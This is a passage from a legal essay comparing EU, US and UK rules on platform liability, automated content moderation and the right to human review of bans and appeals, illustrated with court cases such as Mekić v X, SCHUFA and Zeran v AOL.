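Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), a platform isn't liable for illegal material that a user uploads, as long as it doesn't know about the material and removes it quickly once it does. The platform therefore normally owes no damages when its classifier misses such material. That changes once someone reports the material, because, as PPC Land's *EU finds TikTok and Meta in breach of Digital Services Act* explains, a platform that doesn't act quickly after learning of illegal content loses its immunity.

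A report counts as knowledge only if a careful platform could tell from it, without detailed legal analysis, that the material is illegal. The Act doesn't settle whether a high classifier score counts as knowledge when nobody has looked at the post. If a reviewer has looked at it, the man can more easily argue that the platform knew. Human review can therefore make a platform liable for some misses, even though it reduces their number.

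The immunity doesn't prevent courts from ordering a platform to stop illegal activity. In March 2026, the Amsterdam District Court (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2026) prohibited X and its chatbot Grok from generating and distributing "undressing" images of people who live in the Netherlands. The case went beyond hosting user uploads because Grok generates images itself.

Hosts can also be liable under data protection law despite the immunity. In *Russmedia* (2025), a false advertisement on a Romanian website offered a woman's sexual services and included her photographs and phone number. The website removed it within an hour of her complaint, but the EU's Court of Justice held that an online marketplace can't use its immunity as a host to avoid its data protection duties. It's unclear how far the ruling applies to social networks.

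The photographer's rights are mostly procedural. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires the platform to tell her what it has restricted, which facts and rule it relied on, and how she can challenge the decision. The platform must also disclose whether software detected the problem or made the decision.

Under Article 20, she has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. The man can use the same system if the platform refuses to remove the pictures he reported. Article 20(6) requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints, and platforms can't make these decisions solely by automated means.

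The duty to supervise applies to the complaint, not to the original ban. Supervising might not require a person to read every complaint. For example, a platform could have a language model draft the answers and an employee approve them in batches. Small companies are generally exempt.

If the complaint fails, either person can go to an independent dispute body under Article 21, but its decision doesn't bind the platform. When Appeals Centre Europe, one such body, launched, it planned to charge users €5, refundable if they won, and platforms €90 per case, according to Punto Informatico's *DSA*.

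Article 15 requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. It sets no maximum error rate. It also doesn't specify how to calculate the error rate, which helps explain why the figures in the European reports are hard to compare.

Article 54 lets users seek compensation for losses that a platform causes by breaching its duties under the Act. A wrong ban isn't automatically a breach. The photographer would probably have to rely on her contract if the platform gave reasons and handled her complaint carefully but still misjudged her pictures. The man could argue that the platform handled his report carelessly, but Article 54 covers "recipients of the service", which may exclude someone who doesn't use the platform.

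### The Commission's case against Meta

The European Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta breach their transparency obligations*, it announced preliminary findings that Facebook and Instagram made it too difficult to report illegal content and to challenge moderation decisions, and that people who appealed couldn't explain their reasons or provide evidence. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* reports that the Irish regulator had passed on dozens of complaints from users, and that Meta denied breaking the law.

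Meta reversed 21 million decisions after about 68 million appeals, even without explanations from users, according to El Español's *Bruselas acusa a Meta y Tiktok de vulnerar la Ley de Servicios* (2025). Reviewing the same material again evidently corrected many mistakes. It would have been much less useful to someone like the father in San Francisco, whose case depended on a nurse's request, which the photographs didn't show.

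Late in 2026, the Commission made promises from Meta legally binding instead of imposing a fine. TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content* reports that the fine could have exceeded €12 billion. Meta has four months to carry out the promises. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* reports that people who appeal will be able to write an explanation and attach up to three files. The tool for reporting illegal content will be two clicks away, instead of 11 to 20, and Meta will no longer urge users to consult a lawyer before reporting.

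These changes should help both the photographer and the man, but none of the reported promises covers who reads an explanation or how much time that person has. Fakti.bg's *Meta avoids EU fine but changes Facebook and Instagram* reports that the Commission will monitor Meta's compliance and is continuing separate investigations into matters such as misleading advertisements and the visibility of political posts.

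Like Meta, the shopping platform AliExpress has made such promises. In June 2025, it accepted binding commitments that also covered complaints (European Commission, *Commission makes AliExpress’ commitments under the Digital Services Act binding*, 2025).

### When software alone makes the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, can apply before anyone appeals. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), this right applies only when a decision concerns an individual, relies solely on automated processing, and has a legal or similarly significant effect.

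A company may automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards allows it, or the person explicitly consents. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person must still be able to give their side, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions. The EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the Court also read Article 22 of the GDPR as a general prohibition, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

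The German court that referred the case worried about a gap in protection, because the lender couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA might not have to. That gap is less likely when one platform runs both the classifier and the review team. But the Court's reasoning could still matter to platforms, because a classifier's score might count as the decision if reviewers almost always follow it.

Danny Mekić, a Dutch privacy researcher, tested the rule on moderation. In October 2023, he posted a link to a news article about criticism of an EU plan to scan private messages for child abuse material. X's software reacted to the Dutch word for child pornography and hid his account from searches. He learned of this only when other users told him they couldn't find him. Five days later, X reviewed the post and lifted the restriction, again without telling him.

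X argued that its decision to restrict Mekić's account wasn't automated, because people had set the software's parameters. Rechtbank Amsterdam (2024) rejected this argument because nobody had taken part in the decision itself. The court explained that human involvement would count only if someone with the authority to change the restriction assessed it and considered all the relevant information.

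The court found the effect on Mekić significant partly because he used the account professionally. It also considered what could happen if X reported him to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, such as trouble entering the United States. This second reason is less convincing because the court found too little evidence that X had reported him.

The ruling didn't prohibit automated restrictions. The court accepted that X could restrict an account while investigating, but ordered the company to give Mekić his data and explain the decision, or pay €4,000 a day.

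The next day, in a separate small claim he had brought himself, the Court of Amsterdam (2024) found that X had also breached the Digital Services Act. X's first two replies to him were too vague to meet Article 17, according to Golunova (2024) in *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA*. The court awarded him the $1.87 of his subscription fee that he had asked for. In *The DSA’s first shadow banning case*, Leerssen (2024) believes this was the first award of damages under the Act, but notes that the court didn't decide whether wrongful moderation itself entitles users to compensation.

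The Belgian politician Tom Vandendriessche won much more under the GDPR. In 2021, Meta removed some of his posts, put warnings on his Facebook page and secretly showed the page to fewer people. Stolle (2024), in *Belgian case regarding payment of damages for shadowbanning a politician by META*, reports that a court in Ghent treated only the reduced reach as significant enough for Article 22, because it limited his ability to spread political messages. Meta could show that a person had taken part in only one of the sanctions.

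The court considered whether Meta could rely on the exception for contracts, since it was enforcing terms that the politician had accepted. It could not, because no person had been involved in the restriction and the politician had no way to contest it. A platform that offers a proper human appeal might therefore be able to ban accounts automatically. According to Leerssen, the politician received €27,279. Stolle explains that the damages included money the politician had spent on advertisements to reach his own followers.

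The court found only one of the removals it examined wrong under Meta's own rules, that of a post condemning a terrorist attack. It still held the others unlawful, even though Meta had judged those posts correctly, because Meta hadn't properly told users about automated decisions.

### Whether a quick approval counts

None of these rulings sets a minimum time for human review. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber had dismissed several drivers by automated decision even though employees had been involved, because their role was little more than symbolic. The court's test depends on what the reviewer knows and can do. It closely follows guidelines from European data protection authorities, which reject human involvement that is only a "token gesture".

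A quick approval could still pass the test. Anyone who spent ten seconds reading Mekić's post would probably have seen that it discussed a proposed law. Extra time doesn't help when the relevant information is missing. A reviewer who looked at the medical photographs for ten minutes still wouldn't have learned that a nurse had asked for them.

Reviewers may uphold most flags because they rubber-stamp them or because the flags are right, so the uphold rate alone doesn't show whether review is genuine. On the example platform, 47.5% of flags are right. Reviewers who upheld 98% of them would be accepting at least 96% of the false alarms, which looks like rubber-stamping. But if 97.6% of the flags were right, as TikTok reports for its automated decisions, careful reviewers would also uphold about 98%. To show that review is genuine, a platform could put known false alarms into the queue and count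 how many its reviewers overturn.

Mekić's case shows how hard it is for a user to obtain such evidence. After the first ruling, X gave him an edited version of its "Guano Notes", a log of every action taken on his account. Blik op Nieuws' *X moet persoonsgegevens van gebruiker vrijgeven* reports that in April 2026 an appeal court ordered X to disclose nearly all of it, but not employees' names or the exact times of actions. Swissinfo's *Un tribunal neerlandés obliga a X a revelar uso de datos* reports that the court refused to let X use trade secrets as a general reason to withhold data. But a user who suspected that a reviewer had approved a ban within seconds would need the exact times to prove it.

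Few users could take a case this far. The Dutch consumer regulator had declined Mekić's request to act against X, partly because he was already suing. In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak dat X (Twitter) volledige inzage moet*, a reply to questions in parliament, state secretary for justice Van Bruggen (2026) accepts that an ongoing court case can be a factor in such refusals. She also agrees that people should be able to see their data whatever their legal knowledge or means.

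### American immunity and its limits

American law protects platforms much more strongly than EU law does. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of content someone else provides. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an anonymous user had posted advertisements for offensive T-shirts about the Oklahoma City bombing and listed Kenneth Zeran's phone number. Zeran received threats and complained to AOL, but Section 230 barred him from suing the company for acting too slowly. Under the EU's rules, AOL's immunity would have depended on how quickly it acted once it knew about the posts.

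Section 230 also protects platforms when they take content down. One part covers good-faith decisions to restrict material that a platform considers objectionable. Courts often apply the rule about publishers to removals too, since publishers decide what to leave out. The photographer would face other obstacles, because a platform's terms usually let it close accounts at its discretion, and the constitutional right to free speech restrains the government, not private companies.

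*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Texas and Florida laws that limited how large platforms could moderate. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't considered the laws' full scope. The majority also said that the First Amendment protects a platform's choices in selecting and arranging posts according to its own standards. The Texas law would have required platforms to explain removals and hear appeals, much as the EU does. The Court did not decide whether such duties burden platforms' speech too heavily.

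In a separate opinion, Justice Barrett asked whether the same protection would apply if a platform's owners let an AI tool decide what was hateful. If it doesn't, platforms would have a constitutional reason to keep people involved. They already have a reason under the GDPR, because enough human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22. Both rules could also give platforms a reason to exaggerate what their reviewers do.

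Some recent rulings have narrowed Section 230's protection for platforms when content they left up harms someone. *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) concerned a ten-year-old who died attempting a choking challenge after TikTok's algorithm recommended a video of it. A federal appeals court reasoned that Section 230 protects platforms only from liability for other people's speech, so it doesn't cover a platform's recommendations if those are the platform's own speech, as *Moody* suggested. Another appeals court ruled for the platform in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), which also concerned recommendations, so the law now differs between parts of the country.

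*Estate of Bride v. Yolo* (2024) concerned an anonymous messaging app that had promised to unmask and ban bullies but allegedly ignored complaints. The court let the plaintiffs pursue claims that the app had misled its users, but rejected claims that its design was defective. A platform with no general duty to moderate may therefore be liable if it breaks a specific promise. By the same reasoning, a platform that promised human review of every appeal could face similar claims if it left appeals to software.

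Other plaintiffs base their claims on a platform's design, not on individual posts. TechCentral.ie reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay nearly $16.7 billion to settle claims by most US states that it had designed addictive features and concealed research on their harms. The settlement sets no legal precedent, so it leaves Section 230 unchanged.

### Removal within 48 hours

The man with the intimate pictures has a more direct remedy. The Take It Down Act (2025) makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic fakes. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies, which hash matching is well suited to do. The Federal Trade Commission can seek penalties from platforms that don't comply, but the Act doesn't give the man his own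 right to sue the platform.

The Act protects a platform that removes material in good faith, even if the material turns out to be lawful, and gives the person who posted it no right of appeal. Platforms therefore have a strong reason to remove almost anything that someone reports. Suppose a wrongful removal costs the platform $1 in lost business and ignoring a valid request costs it $50,000. By the earlier formula, removal is cheaper whenever the request has more than about a 1 in 50,000 chance of being valid, and human review is never worth paying for if it costs more than $1. If the photographer posts a nude portrait with the model's consent, a competitor could get it removed with a false request.

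### Codes of practice in the United Kingdom

Britain's Online Safety Act (2023) regulates platforms' systems more than their individual decisions. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a company that breaches its duties under the Act up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The Act doesn't generally let users sue for damages over these breaches.

Ofcom's codes of practice describe measures that platforms can take to comply with their duties. A platform that chooses other measures must be able to show that they meet those duties. The first codes, in effect since March 2025, recommend that certain platforms use hash matching to find child sexual abuse material and have people review a suitable proportion of the matches. They also recommend that large or risky platforms set targets for the speed and accuracy of moderation and give moderators enough training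 and resources. The draft amendments described in the first section would extend automated detection. Neither the codes nor the draft amendments require a person to approve every removal.

Both claimants can complain to the platform, and the man doesn't need an account to do so. If the platform decides it wrongly treated the photographer's pictures as illegal, it should restore them. The Act also requires a platform to tell users that they can sue for breach of contract if it removes their content or bans them in violation of its own terms. Suing can help only if those terms limit what the platform can do.

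Britain has also rewritten its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows companies to automate most significant decisions if they inform people, let them contest the decision, and let them ask for human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health or political opinions. The Act defines a decision as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", so British courts may also have to decide when a person's quick approval counts as meaningful.

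### The dispute over mandatory human review

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies and argued that human review, which lawmakers often treat as an obvious safeguard, can make things worse. Research suggests that people often can't do the checking these policies expect. Requiring human oversight can still make a flawed system seem legitimate, and it lets those who built or bought the system shift responsibility to the reviewer, as with the operator in the previous section.

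Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all before they adopt it, and to provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public should then be able to review that evidence. If the same rules applied to moderation, a platform couldn't defend a classifier that raises many false alarms by pointing to its human reviewers, unless it had tested how many of those false alarms the reviewers corrected.

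The experiments described earlier partly support Green. The Siemens workers who saw only a score did worse than the machine alone, but those who also saw a heatmap did slightly better. Human oversight can work under some conditions, which strengthens his case for testing it but not for abandoning it. His argument also concerns government decisions, and a platform doesn't have a government's power over people.

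The case for letting users appeal to a person need not depend on accuracy. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Brennan-Marquez and Henderson argue that in a democracy, those who judge others should be open to judgment themselves. A human reviewer could one day lose an account and have to ask a stranger to believe an explanation, but a classifier never could. On this view, the photographer is owed a human reviewer even if a machine would be more accurate. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson write mainly about criminal justice, where the stakes are higher. Their argument is more persuasive for a ban that ends someone's livelihood or implies child abuse than for a deleted comment.

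Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, doubts that people have such a right and suggests that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision may be preferable. Insisting on human review could leave many more people wrongly banned. Suppose 100,000 people appeal against wrongful bans, and software would reject 5% of their appeals while human reviewers would reject 10%. Human review would then leave 5,000 more people wrongly banned than software would.

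A platform could avoid much of this harm by letting software grant appeals but requiring a person to confirm every refusal. In the example, at most 5,000 people would then stay wrongly banned, and fewer if the reviewers caught some of the software's mistakes. The platform would have to check that the software wasn't restoring too many dangerous accounts. Article 20(6) may prohibit this arrangement, because it makes no exception for automated decisions in the user's favour.

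Green's objection and the case for human appeals are compatible in principle. A platform can test its classifier as if nobody were going to correct it and still let banned users appeal to a person. But that appeal has little value if the reviewer has no time to consider it. Meta received its 68 million appeals over about 18 months. About 210 full-time reviewers could handle them at 30 seconds each, but Meta would need more than 4,000 to spend ten minutes on each, enough to read an explanation and open three attachments. A law that requires human review but sets no standard for it lets the platform choose the quicker, cheaper review.

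The timing of human review affects the two claimants differently. If a person has to approve every removal, the man's pictures stay online while they wait for review, and other people can copy them. If software removes posts and bans accounts first, the photographer loses customers until someone reads her appeal. Prior human review is easier to justify for permanent bans than for suspected intimate images, because a platform can restore her account later but can't recall every copy of his pictures.
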